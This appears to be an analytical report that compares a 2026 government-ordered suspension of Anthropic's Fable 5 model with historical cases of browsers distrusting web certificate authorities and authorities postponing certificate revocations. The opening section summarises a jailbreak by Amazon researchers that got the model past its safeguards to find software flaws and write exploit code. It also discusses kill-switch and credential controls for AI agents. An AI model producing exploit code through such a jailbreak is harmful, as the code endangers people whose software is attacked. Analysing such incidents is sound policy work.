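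On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a letter placing both models under export controls. Anthropic now needed a license to send either model abroad or to provide it to a foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick wrote that he imposed the controls because military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

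Officials gave Anthropic a more specific reason orally. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and had got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described it as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic later tested eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own small Haiku 4.5, and all eight could produce the same exploit. The demonstrated ability therefore remained widely available after the withdrawal. A better reason for concern is that a later jailbreak might expose the rest of the underlying model's hacking skills, which Anthropic says exceed those of any other model.

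The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users from a defined set of countries but applied the restriction to all foreign nationals. It is also unsettled whether a reply to a prompt sent from abroad counts as an export. The Commerce Department regularly sends private letters of this type to block particular sales of chip technology to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Customers could not read the letter until Bloomberg published it on June 16.

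### How access ended

The times below are Eastern. They come from Anthropic, Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), and two status notices copied by the monitoring service IsDown, *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). IsDown's copies appear to use UTC.

| Time on June 12 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early in the day | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw its latest model, by an official's account |
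| 1:00 p.m. | Officials call and give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, by an Anthropic source's account |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the letter |
| 8:50 p.m. | Claude's status page announces the suspension |
| 9:26 p.m. | Amazon's cloud service, AWS, announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions |
| About 10:00 p.m. | Users have lost access to Fable 5 |

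Users had practically no notice, since the status page announced the suspension after it had happened. Anthropic had a few hours' notice, though its source told Axios that the callers did not explain the threat.

The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off US citizens as well because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Credentials could in principle have let Anthropic cut off fewer users, but a certificate naming the country of an agent's operator would not have been enough. Legion, a US company that makes software for lawyers, has Canadian developers working from Canada. A certificate identifying Legion as American would have let them keep using Fable 5, in breach of the order. Anthropic would have needed proof of nationality for each person behind an agent, and Web Bot Auth's designers tried to avoid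 that kind of personal tracking.

### What stopped and what people lost

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from its chat service, its developer platform, and its agent products Claude Code and Claude Cowork. Customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry also lost access to it. GitHub suspended it the same day across its Copilot coding assistant, including Copilot's cloud agent (GitHub, 2026).

All of Anthropic's other models stayed available. Copilot users could still choose Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 or Haiku 4.5. An agent set up to call Fable 5 by name would presumably have failed until a person or its software switched it to another model. The older models were also less capable. In GitHub's tests of autonomous coding, Fable 5 had finished equivalent work with fewer tool calls than earlier top Claude models.

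The timing probably limited the damage. Fable 5 had been out for three days, so most customers had been using something else the week before, and Copilot's business customers had it only if an administrator had switched it on. Withdrawing a model that companies had built on for a year would have been much more disruptive.

Nobody appears to have published figures for the agents that stopped, the jobs they left unfinished or the money their operators lost. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That figure seems to include everyone who could have used Fable 5, not only those who were relying on it.

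The clearest individual complaint came from Legion, which sued the government on June 23. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" and said it had instantly lost the latest tool at the center of its development work, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). The article gives no monetary estimate of the harm. Legion had a strong incentive to emphasize the harm because it was asking a court to lift the order, and it could still use Opus 4.8.

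Anthropic had recently opened its Mythos program to more than 150 organizations, many of which were using the technology to find flaws in their own systems. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban, arguing that it took the best models away from defenders. Some analysts at the National Security Agency also lost access to Mythos 5, although the agency may have kept earlier versions, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

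The only dollar figures are forecasts about Anthropic itself. FutureSearch put the company's value in a bad scenario at about $627 billion during the ban, rising toward $720 billion after it ended.

### The return on July 1

The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after it became unavailable.

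In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. When a request to Fable 5 is blocked, the user now sees a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8. The classifier is a far narrower remedy than withdrawing the model, though it also interrupts more harmless coding work. It wasn't available on June 12, and the dispute was partly about whether Fable 5 should have stayed online while Anthropic prepared a fix.

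Fable 5 returned under the same name with different safeguards, so relying parties could not have distinguished the repaired service from the old one using a certificate that listed only "Fable 5". This didn't matter because Anthropic controlled the service and could update it for everyone. If customers had been running their own copies, relying parties would have needed a more exact version number to readmit the repaired copies and keep refusing the rest.

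### Stopping a model at its servers

An agent built on Fable 5 sends a request to a server each time it needs the model to choose its next step. The customer never receives the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so once the server refuses these requests, the agent cannot use the model, whatever credentials it holds and wherever it runs.

This method avoids most of the delays described earlier. Relying parties have no list to fetch and no stored result to replace, and an agent without a working model can do little with a bank session that is still open. An operator can't evade the ban by relabelling its agents, because the server can identify the model it is running. The hours of delay on June 12 came from deciding to comply and making the change at Anthropic and its partners.

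| | Stopping the model at its servers | Revoking the model's credentials |
|---|---|---|
| What ends | The model's answers | Acceptance by relying parties |
| Who has to act | The developer and any cloud companies that offer the model | The issuer, then every relying party |
| Copies run by outsiders | Keep working | Lose access wherever a valid credential is required |
| Use that involves no relying party | Ends | Continues |

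The last row matters most for this case. The government feared that people would ask the models to find software flaws and then exploit those flaws. Someone can ask for them in a chat window without the model presenting a credential to a bank or a website, so revoking agents' certificates would hardly have addressed the danger.

Stopping the model leaves the agent's access to other systems in place. An agent that lost Fable 5 presumably kept its tokens for email, databases and code, and jobs it had already scheduled could still run. The reverse happened to Salesloft's AI agents, which lost their connection to Salesforce and kept working from old data.

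### When credentials would add something

The most important case is a model whose weights are already public. One of the eight models that reproduced the exploit was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has published the weights of earlier Kimi models. A developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer. Relying parties could still refuse agents that run such a model if they required an auditor or hardware to prove which model each agent runs. But the ban would protect only the services that check, and anyone who had downloaded the model could still use it to find flaws in software.

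Credentials could also help when a cloud company runs a model on the developer's behalf. AWS announced the withdrawal about half an hour after Anthropic did. If a cloud company had refused to withdraw a model, or had taken days to do it, an issuer of credentials for that model could have let relying parties reject agents still running there.

A developer might be unable or unwilling to act. By the officials' account, Anthropic turned down their requests on June 12 and complied only with a legal order. A foreign company might ignore such an order, and a company that had lost control of its systems might be unable to obey it. In either case, a root authority above the developer could revoke the developer's issuer without its help. The root would have to be independent of the developer, because a hierarchy the developer controlled would fail when the developer's servers did.

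According to CyberScoop, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, order leading AI companies to install controls that can slow, suspend or shut down their systems. These controls would not affect model weights that other people had already copied.

Finally, credentials help when the problem is an agent's instructions or its operator. The operator can replace a withdrawn model with another, but revoking the operator's issuer would stop the agent whichever model it used.

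### A ban on a developer

In early March, three months before the withdrawal, the Pentagon acted against Anthropic as a company by declaring it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had wanted guarantees that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, but the Pentagon had insisted on terms allowing "any lawful purpose". The designation required the military to stop using Anthropic's models and barred defense contractors from using them on government contracts (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

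In the terms used for certificates, this was distrust. Anthropic's servers kept running, and one group of customers had to stop using them. The two measures therefore disabled quite different classes:

| Use of a model | June withdrawal | Pentagon designation |
|---|---|---|
| A shop in Berlin uses Fable 5 | Stopped | Unaffected |
| The same shop uses Opus 4.8 | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| A defense contractor uses Opus 4.8 on a government contract | Unaffected | Banned |
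| The contractor uses Opus 4.8 for a private customer | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| The contractor uses Anthropic's next model on a government contract | Unaffected | Banned |

The designation covers models that Anthropic has not yet built. That makes sense if the objection is to the company, since a new release would not remove that objection, but much less sense for a technical fault, which may exist in one version and not in the next. A company that lost Fable 5 could switch to another Claude model under the same account, while a contractor under the designation had to find another developer.

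Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* reports that Anthropic challenged the designation in court, including through a complaint to an appeals court in Washington, DC, about the law on supply-chain risks in government purchasing.

The Pentagon seems to have found the class too broad. Axios' April *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA, part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos despite the designation, and one source said other parts of the department were using it too. Analysts told Breaking Defense (2026) that the government had banned most of Anthropic's products but made an exception for Mythos, whose hacking skills it wanted.

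## Distrusted web certificate authorities: DigiNotar, CNNIC, Symantec and Entrust

The Pentagon's designation bound only the military and its contractors, but a browser maker's decision to stop trusting a certificate authority affects everyone who uses the browser. Visitors to a site that the authority certified see a security warning until the site's owner gets a certificate from another authority, even if the owner did nothing wrong.

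Browser makers have distrusted certificate authorities several times since 2011, and in the four cases below they found ways to spare more of the innocent sites.

| Authority | Year | What browsers stopped accepting | What they still accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | 2011 | Everything it had signed | Dutch government certificates, for a few days |
| CNNIC | 2015 | Its roots | A published list of existing certificates, for a limited time |
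| Symantec | 2017–2018 | Certificates from its old system, in two stages | Certificates from separately run intermediates |
| Entrust | 2024 | Certificates logged after a cut-off date | Earlier certificates, until they expired |

### DigiNotar: every certificate at once

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that began in 1998 as a venture of notaries. It certified websites and electronic signatures, and also issued certificates under PKIoverheid, the Dutch government's hierarchy. An independent auditor checked the company every year, according to *Operation Black Tulip* by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

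An intruder broke into DigiNotar's outer network on June 17, 2011. The intruder reached the part of the network with the signing servers on July 1 and issued the first false certificate on July 10, according to *Black Tulip* (2012), by Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues at Fox-IT, the security firm that DigiNotar later hired. DigiNotar noticed the false certificates on July 19 and revoked 332 of them in three batches that month, by the figures in Fox-IT's *Interim Report*. It missed one for Google's domains and did not warn Mozilla.

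Attackers used the Google certificate for weeks to intercept traffic between Google and its users in Iran. Many of the victims' browsers checked the certificate with DigiNotar's OCSP server. DigiNotar had not revoked it, so the checks protected nobody, but investigators could use them to roughly estimate the number of victims. The requests came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. DigiNotar had known about the break-in for 39 days when the attack came to light around August 27, after an Iranian user reported a browser warning on logging in to Gmail.

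Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates, but blocking those would not have been enough. The intruder had controlled all eight signing servers and tampered with the logs, which were mostly on the same machines, so nobody could tell how many more false certificates existed. A false certificate might also have the same serial number and dates as a genuine one, in which case revoking it would have disabled both.

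Mozilla removed DigiNotar's root within days of the discovery. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives the reasons: DigiNotar had kept quiet for six weeks, the extent of the breach was unknown, and attackers were already using the false certificates. Earlier that year, another authority, Comodo, had reported its false certificates immediately, and Mozilla had blocked only those certificates.

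Browsers could still trust some DigiNotar certificates after its root was removed, because Entrust and the Dutch state had also certified some of its intermediates, much as a second root certified Alder in the earlier example. A participant in Mozilla's bug tracker pointed to a Dutch website whose chain ran through Entrust, and concluded that Firefox would have to ban DigiNotar's issuers explicitly. About a week after its first update, Microsoft sent out a second to block six more DigiNotar certificates that Entrust and another authority, GTE, had cross-signed, according to *More on DigiNotar Certificates, and September Bulletins* (2011).

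#### The exemption for the Dutch government

Browsers could also still trust DigiNotar certificates through the Dutch state's own root, PKIoverheid. The government's computer emergency team said that DigiNotar issued these certificates separately from its others and that the intruder had not compromised them. At the team's request, Mozilla exempted them from its block. Google made the same exception, according to The Register (2011).

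Mozilla's exemption had a bug. Firefox recognized exempt chains by the name of the state's root, but the state had two roots with slightly different names and the patch listed only one. In *Remove the exemptions for the Staat der Nederlanden root*, gerv reported that Firefox was therefore blocking sites it should have allowed. Other participants added examples, including city sites for Eindhoven and Valkenswaard.

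Developers had already written a correction when the government withdrew its assurance, and Mozilla then dropped the exemption for both roots. Fox-IT had been unable to rule out false PKIoverheid certificates. These certificates chained to a root outside DigiNotar, but the intermediate that signed them ran on a DigiNotar server that the intruder had entered. The exemption should have depended on who could use the key, not on the structure of the chain.

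#### The delayed update

In the early hours of September 3, the Dutch government announced that it no longer trusted DigiNotar's certificates and had taken over the company's operations. The takeover was partly meant to stop foreign software makers from distrusting every certificate under the state's root, whichever authority had issued it. This account comes from the justice inspectorate's (Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie) review of the crisis, *Evaluatie van de rijkscrisisorganisatie tijdens de DigiNotar-crisis*.

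Microsoft was about to send Windows computers an update that would block all DigiNotar certificates. Because Windows also checks certificates when computers exchange data with each other, officials feared that the update would interrupt payments, court documents and access to the population register. They asked Microsoft to wait. Microsoft hesitated, partly because its rivals were going ahead, but agreed on the morning of September 5. The update went out worldwide on September 6, but in the Netherlands it was optional until September 13.

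The delay was less dangerous because people using Windows Vista or later were already protected from the false certificates that Microsoft knew of. *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise* (Forstrom, 2011) explains that all of these certificates depended on two DigiNotar roots, which Microsoft had removed from its trusted list on August 29. The delay mainly gave the government time to replace its own certificates.

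#### What broke

DigiNotar issued certificates to few public websites. The researcher Peter Gutmann, who compiled an account of the affair for a cryptography mailing list, put the number of its ordinary public certificates at about 700. Only 29 of those were on the million most visited sites, all of them in the Netherlands. But organizations had to replace 58,000 certificates in total, because DigiNotar mainly served the Dutch government and the people who dealt with it. An estimate of the disruption based on scanning the web would have missed nearly all of it.

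Lawyers alone had about 13,000 certificates to replace, and their bar association went back to exchanging paper with the courts. On September 12, the day before the automatic update, about 29% of the smaller municipalities were not ready, even though the government had formed seven teams of specialists to help. Some organizations, including the tax authority, blocked the update to give themselves more time. A new taxi computer designed to use DigiNotar certificates was about six months late.

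The ministers in charge told parliament in *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (Tweede Kamer, 2011) that the update had caused only limited disruption, mostly to the online services of a few municipalities. Critical systems either had switched to new certificates or had a fallback. The extra week probably helped a lot to limit the disruption.

In a comment on Mozilla's announcement, Ken Dawber accused Mozilla of acting as "judge, jury and executioner" and of harming large numbers of innocent customers. He suggested letting a competent authority run DigiNotar while an outside body decided the case. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla replied that a new operator could not recall the false certificates, which put many more people at risk than the removal harmed. The Dutch government did take over DigiNotar, but DigiNotar's customers still had to replace all their certificates. Its parent company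 wound it up soon afterwards.

### CNNIC: a list of certificates to spare

CNNIC, the Chinese internet registry, ran a certificate authority that all the major browsers trusted. On March 20, 2015, Google learned of unauthorized certificates for several of its domains (Langley, 2015, *Maintaining digital certificate security*). CNNIC had certified an Egyptian company, MCS Holdings, as an intermediate issuer. According to Darknet (2015), MCS had used its power to issue certificates in a firewall that intercepted encrypted traffic on its internal network. Such a device gives each user a false certificate for the site they are visiting, so it can read the traffic before passing it on.

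Chrome and recent versions of Firefox would have rejected the false Google certificates because both browsers contained a built-in list of the keys to expect from Google. Most other sites had no such protection. CNNIC revoked the MCS intermediate, which invalidated everything that MCS had signed and nothing else.

On April 1, twelve days after learning of the certificates, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting CNNIC's roots as well. Google accepted that the certificates had not left MCS's test network and did not believe there were any others. Revoking the intermediate had dealt with MCS, but it could not stop CNNIC from giving the same power to another unsuitable company. CNNIC could reapply once it started recording all its certificates in public logs, according to The Register (2015).

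To limit the harm to CNNIC's customers, Google published a list of existing certificates that Chrome would temporarily accept. Virus Bulletin's *Google 'suspends' CNNIC from Chrome's certificate store* (2015) observes that cryptography has no way to suspend an authority, so Google had to remove the root and list the exceptions. Google did not give the number of sites in its announcement.

A list of accepted certificates is stricter than a cut-off date. If CNNIC had backdated a new certificate, Chrome would still have rejected it because it was not on the list. The browser has to compare whole certificates, though, because the DigiNotar case showed that a false certificate can have the same serial number as a genuine one.

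A list of certificates to keep trusting might have helped some of DigiNotar's customers. Mozilla was using data from a survey of web certificates to contact affected sites, and if the survey predated the break-in, browsers could have kept trusting the certificates in it. That would have covered public websites but not the certificates that government computers used among themselves, which were the larger problem.

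### Symantec: two deadlines and an exemption

Symantec was one of the largest certificate authorities on the web, whose brands included VeriSign, Thawte, GeoTrust and RapidSSL. In January 2017, someone posted details of questionable Symantec certificates on a forum for security professionals, according to Silicon Republic's *Google finalises plans to distrust Symantec certificates*. Google concluded that Symantec had let several other organizations issue certificates without proper oversight. gHacks' *Google* adds that Symantec had known about the weaknesses.

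Blocking Symantec's certificates immediately, as browsers had done with DigiNotar's, would have put warnings on a large part of the web. Google instead negotiated in public for months and published its final timetable for distrusting them in September (Google, 2017).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 11, 2017 | Google publishes the timetable |
| December 1, 2017 | Last day to get a certificate from Symantec's old system |
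| From March 15, 2018 | Chrome 66 rejects certificates issued before June 1, 2016 |
| October 2018 | Chrome 70 rejects all remaining certificates from the old system |

Customers therefore had about 13 months, and splitting the certificates by age spread the replacement work over two deadlines. A site could move to any other authority, or stay with the Symantec brands and get its new certificate from an independent company that ran the issuing system for Symantec. DigiCert, which took over the business, called the distrust unprecedented and said that replacing certificates in time for Chrome 70 would also meet the requirements of Firefox, Edge and Safari (DigiCert, 2018).

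The slow timetable was appropriate because Symantec had been careless about who could issue certificates, but no intruder was signing new ones every day. The drawback was that, for over a year, Chrome kept accepting certificates from a system that Google had decided not to trust.

#### How Chrome exempted some intermediates

Some companies had their own intermediate issuers under Symantec's roots. Google had one and Apple had seven. These companies had never relied on Symantec to check or sign their certificates, so distrusting Symantec's roots would have disabled those certificates because of Symantec's mistakes. Moving to another root within a year would also have been difficult. A company might have built its products to accept only chains that ended at Symantec, or might have needed to test many devices with a new authority.

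Chrome's developers keep the relevant certificates in a directory with separate folders for Symantec's roots, "excluded" intermediates and "managed" ones, as Google's *Symantec Certificates* describes. An excluded intermediate had to have existed already, have current audits and have a key that Symantec had never controlled. Managed intermediates belonged to the independent companies issuing replacement certificates. In outline, the check worked like this:

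1. Chrome builds the chain from the website's certificate to a root. If the chain doesn't involve a Symantec root, the special rules don't apply.
2. If it does, Chrome looks in the chain for an excluded intermediate. If it finds one, it treats the certificate like any other.
3. If it finds a managed intermediate instead, it accepts the certificate on condition that it meets extra requirements, such as public logging.
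4. If it finds neither, it applies the timetable.

The rules gave these results for four certificates that were otherwise valid:

| Certificate | Chrome 66 | Chrome 70 |
|---|---|---|
| From Symantec's old system, May 2016 | Rejected | Rejected |
| From Symantec's old system, July 2017 | Accepted | Rejected |
| From a managed intermediate, January 2018 | Accepted | Accepted |
| From Apple's intermediate | Accepted | Accepted |

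The list had to identify each exempt intermediate by its key. If it had used only names, as Mozilla's exemption for the Dutch state did, a Symantec root could have certified a new issuer under an exempt name.

Google also had to account for cross-signing, because Symantec's old system had recently signed certificates for two DigiCert roots that Chrome already trusted independently. Without an exception, Chrome might have treated DigiCert's own customers as Symantec's. According to Chrome Unboxed, Google added both roots to the exempt group.

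Google had published a sound test for exemption that others could meet, though one could object that it was exempting itself from its own decision. The Dutch exemption had failed because DigiNotar ran the exempt issuer, whereas Symantec had never held the keys of Apple's or Google's intermediates, so nothing that went wrong inside Symantec could have produced a false certificate from them.

### Entrust: a cut-off date

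Entrust had suffered no known break-in. In June 2024, Dickson (2024), in *[INFORMATIONAL] Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, announced that six months of public incident reports had shown a pattern of concerning behavior. Google judges an authority partly by how it handles such incidents and expects it to show improvement. Entrust's slowness to revoke faulty certificates was part of the background. Entrust's chief executive, Todd Wilkinson, told customers that the events had no security implications and that their certificates were secure, according to Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*.

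Google was concerned about Entrust's future conduct, and its remedy affected only future certificates. Chrome would reject an Entrust certificate if its earliest log timestamp was after November 11, 2024. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) explains that the company moved this date slightly later than first planned to match a major Chrome release.

The timestamp comes from the public logs where authorities record their certificates. When a log receives a certificate, it returns a signed receipt with the time, and Chrome requires such receipts before accepting a public certificate. Because the log's operator signs the time, an authority can't backdate a certificate on its own.

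Firefox's 2011 block on DigiNotar had relied on a weaker kind of date, one that DigiNotar's own software wrote into each certificate. Users could click past the warning for certificates dated before July 1, 2011, but not for later ones. Veditz conceded that an intruder who had created a signing certificate could have forged the date.

With a cut-off date, an existing site keeps working, and its owner only has to choose a new authority when the certificate is due for renewal. At the time, a public web certificate could last up to 398 days, so one that Entrust issued on November 11, 2024 would have expired by mid-December 2025. By then Chrome would have stopped accepting Entrust certificates without having rejected any that were in use on the cut-off date.

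DigiCert, a competitor that wanted Entrust's customers, warned that changing or reissuing a certificate after the deadline would make it untrusted. The deadline also varied by browser. DigiCert lists November 15 for Apple and November 30 for Mozilla, so a site that bought an Entrust certificate on November 20 would have worked in Firefox but not in Chrome or Safari.

#### Why a cut-off date cannot stop a thief

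Suppose a thief had stolen an Entrust signing key on June 28, 2024, the day after Google's announcement. Chrome would have accepted any certificate the thief issued and logged before the cut-off date, 136 days later. The last of these could have stayed valid for another 398 days. The thief could therefore have kept impersonating websites for about a year and a half unless someone noticed the false certificates and revoked them.

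If Google had chosen an immediate cut-off date instead, the thief could not have made new certificates that updated versions of Chrome accepted, but could still have used the ones already made. Honest customers would also have had no time to change authority before their next renewal. A cut-off date before the theft would have made Chrome reject all the thief's certificates, along with every genuine one that Entrust had issued after that date.

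A cut-off date therefore works for a careless or slow authority if its existing certificates are sound. It would not have worked for DigiNotar, because some of its existing certificates were unsound and nobody knew which ones to keep.

### Decisions in 2025 and 2026

Google used the same method again in 2025. On May 30 it announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom, in Taiwan, and Netlock, in Hungary. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* cites a loss of confidence in both companies' reliability. The cut-off was July 31, and Chrome began enforcing it with version 139. Customers had 62 days' notice, compared with 137 days for Entrust's customers. Certificates issued before the cut-off stayed valid until they expired.

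Several of the 2026 changes imply no misconduct. Wilson (2026), in *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)*, described Mozilla's April changes as ongoing maintenance, made partly at the authorities' own request. Mozilla also stops trusting a root for websites once its key is more than 15 years old. In April 2026 this applied to keys from 2006 and 2007, according to Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles*.

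On July 1, 2026, Chrome was due to remove three DigiCert roots because Google now wants website roots to be used only for websites. DigiCert told customers in *Google Chrome Root Removal* that website certificates issued before that date would stay trusted until they expired. Google had used this method to remove an unreliable authority, and it had since become a routine way to retire old keys. Certificates for signing software were unaffected because they don't depend on the browser.

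Google will also limit each authority to two active website roots in Chrome from September 15, 2027. To prepare, DigiCert scheduled November 12, 2026 for moving new certificates from all its brands, including GeoTrust, Thawte and RapidSSL, to newer roots. Fewer roots are easier to supervise, but more websites will depend on each one, so removing a root outright in an emergency would cut off more websites that weren't at fault. Cut-off dates and exempt intermediates will matter more because they can limit that disruption.

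### Distrusting an issuer of agent certificates

Of these methods, exempting intermediates would be the easiest to apply to agents. Suppose banks stop trusting the root above Alder and Birch, but Birch created its own key and has passed independent audits. A bank could add Birch's key to its trusted set and remove the root, so that Birch's agents would keep working and Alder's would stop. This would be unsafe if the root's operator also hosted Birch's key, as DigiNotar did for the Dutch state. A hierarchy for agents could include a public record of who holds each intermediate's key, so that banks would know before an emergency.

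The speed with which browsers can distrust an authority would be harder to copy for agents. A few companies make nearly all browsers and send updates to every copy. During the DigiNotar crisis, a Mozilla developer estimated that Firefox needed about 24 hours to prepare another update. Agents send their requests to banks, shops and tool servers that run many different kinds of software, and no company can change what all of them trust the way a browser maker can. The closest equivalent is a company such as Cloudflare or Visa, whose list many sites follow.

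Websites can also switch to a new authority, which agents may not be able to do. A site can prove to another authority that it controls its domain without the old authority's help. An agent whose certificate comes from its operator's or platform's issuer might do something similar if relying parties accept more than one root. But if the issuer represents the model's developer, only the developer may be able to confirm which model the agent runs. If banks stopped trusting Xenon's issuer, an operator might have to switch to another developer's model and then test whether the agent still does its job.

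Short-lived certificates also make it harder to withdraw trust gradually. Entrust's customers could keep their certificates for up to 398 days after the cut-off, but an agent with a one-hour certificate would be out of service within the hour. A gradual withdrawal would have to work like CNNIC's list, with relying parties accepting new certificates for listed agents until a fixed date and rejecting all other agents. The list would have to identify agents by something that lasts longer than a certificate, such as a permanent ID or key.

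The largest difference from agent credentials is that in all four cases the authority had failed, while most of the websites it had certified were sound. It therefore made sense to spare existing certificates and let the sites move to other authorities. If Xenon 2 has a dangerous flaw, however, its issuer may have done everything correctly. The certificates accurately identify the model, and a new certificate from a more careful issuer would leave the agent just as dangerous.

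A cut-off date like Entrust's would then leave the flawed agents already running trusted and reject later ones, which may run a repaired version. Symantec's first deadline is a better pattern, because browsers rejected the oldest certificates and kept accepting newer ones. Relying parties could likewise refuse any Xenon 2 certificate issued before the repair. But an operator could renew the certificate without replacing the old model, so the issuer would have to confirm that each agent runs the repaired version before signing a new certificate.

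## Mass revocations that were postponed: Let's Encrypt and DigiCert

Google could give Entrust's customers months to move because it chose the timetable. An authority that finds a fault in its own certificates has much less time. The Baseline Requirements, the industry's rules for web certificates, allow 24 hours or five days, depending on the fault, to revoke a website's certificate and seven days to revoke an intermediate certificate. Authorities missed these deadlines in the three cases below, mainly because they expected prompt revocation to do more harm than the fault.

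### Let's Encrypt in 2020

A domain's owner can publish a CAA record, which lists the authorities allowed to certify the domain. After Let's Encrypt confirmed that a customer controlled a domain, it relied on that result for 30 days, but it had to check the CAA record again if more than eight hours had passed. In *Let's Encrypt*, a report on Mozilla's public bug tracker, jsha (2020) explains that if a customer requested one certificate for ten domains that all needed a new check, the software checked one domain ten times and skipped the other nine.

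An engineer confirmed the bug at 03:08 UTC on February 29, 2020. Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates two minutes later and had a fix running by 05:22. The bug had affected 3,048,289 of Let's Encrypt's roughly 116 million active certificates, and the deadline for revoking the affected ones was 03:00 on March 5.

Few of these certificates were likely to be dangerous. A problem could arise only if a domain's owner had banned Let's Encrypt shortly before someone requested another certificate for that domain. When Let's Encrypt investigated, only 443 domain names in the affected certificates had records that excluded it. Let's Encrypt asked the browser makers for an exemption, according to a second report by jaas, titled *Let's Encrypt*. Mozilla replied that it grants no exemptions and that a certificate authority must decide for itself whether revoking on time would do more harm than good.

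Let's Encrypt revoked 1,711,396 of the 3,048,289 affected certificates (56%) by the deadline. Customers had already replaced nearly all of these. Let's Encrypt's *2020.02.29 CAA Rechecking Bug* (2020) identifies only 445 that the company revoked as a priority because of their CAA records. The revocation therefore probably interrupted a few hundred sites at most. Let's Encrypt did not revoke the other 1,336,893, and its scans found about 65% of them still in use.

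Its main argument for waiting was that many of the sites' visitors who saw a revocation warning would search for a way around it, and the top Google result for Firefox's error message explained how to turn off revocation checks. They would be unlikely to turn the checks on again, so they would also lose protection from certificates revoked for serious reasons.

Let's Encrypt then checked twice a week for affected certificates that had been newly replaced, and revoked them. The last affected certificate expired or was revoked on May 29, 85 days after the deadline. The delay could not have lasted much longer, because Let's Encrypt's certificates are valid for only 90 days.

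### Intermediates that could undo their own revocation

In July 2020, several certificate authorities faced the same decision about intermediates. *The curious case of the Dangerous Delegated Responder Cert* (Sleevi, 2020) reports about 293 intermediate certificates marked in a way that let their holders sign OCSP certificate-status responses. Most of the authorities had apparently not intended this, and *Intermediate certificates with OCSP capability cause trouble* (Böck, 2020) traces the mistake to how Microsoft's certificate software behaves.

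Suppose the root in the earlier example had put this mark in Alder's certificate. After the root revoked Alder, whoever held Alder's key could sign an answer listing Alder as still good, and some software would accept it. They could do the same for Birch if Birch were revoked. Sleevi therefore wanted the authorities to destroy the keys as well as revoke the certificates. The seven-day deadline applied because the certificates also lacked an extension that the rules required.

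The objections came from customers as well as authorities:

- Mark Arnott had to replace just over 300 certificates for healthcare systems during the pandemic, which meant coordinating more than 30 people. One partner's software accepted only certificates it already knew and needed 30 days' notice of a change.
- Rufus Buschart of Siemens had about 700,000 affected email certificates, all on smart cards. They had nothing to do with websites, and Buschart described Siemens as "collateral damage".
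- Pedro Fuentes of WISeKey, a Swiss authority, argued that the danger was small where the same company held the keys of both the root and the intermediate. Sleevi answered that outsiders had no way to confirm that such a company was not misusing them.

Mozilla's Ben Wilson decided not to hold authorities to the seven-day deadline because he judged that the revocations could do more damage than the problem warranted. Firefox already ignored status answers signed by these intermediates. Sleevi objected that other software was still exposed, and that Mozilla was disadvantaging authorities that had prepared for such an emergency.

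The delays varied widely. The figures below come from *GlobalSign*, a bug report that Sleevi opened, Vermote (2020), in *GlobalSign*, and Bernal, in *DigiCert*:

| Intermediates | Active certificates beneath them | Revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Six of GlobalSign's | Not given | July 8, 2020, on time |
| Two of GlobalSign's, with other companies' issuers below them | About 1 million at first | July 11, 2020, three days late |
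| One of GlobalSign's, for personal certificates | 400,000 | Planned for February 24, 2021, 231 days late |
| Four run by Microsoft under a DigiCert root | 631,247 in October 2020 | February 16, 2021, 223 days late |

The second row is the best evidence that an authority can revoke a very large class. GlobalSign dealt with these two intermediates first because outside companies held some of the keys beneath them, which made misuse harder to rule out. By July 8, it had moved about 800,000 certificates to other issuers. Three days later, it revoked the two intermediates, which also disabled 30 intermediate certificates below them.

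GlobalSign took the extra three days because one customer, Kyushu Electric Power, asked for them. The company needed the certificates to run its grid and was dealing with floods in southern Japan. Every other issuer under those two intermediates also stayed valid for those three days. One essential member under a shared issuer can therefore delay action against all the others.

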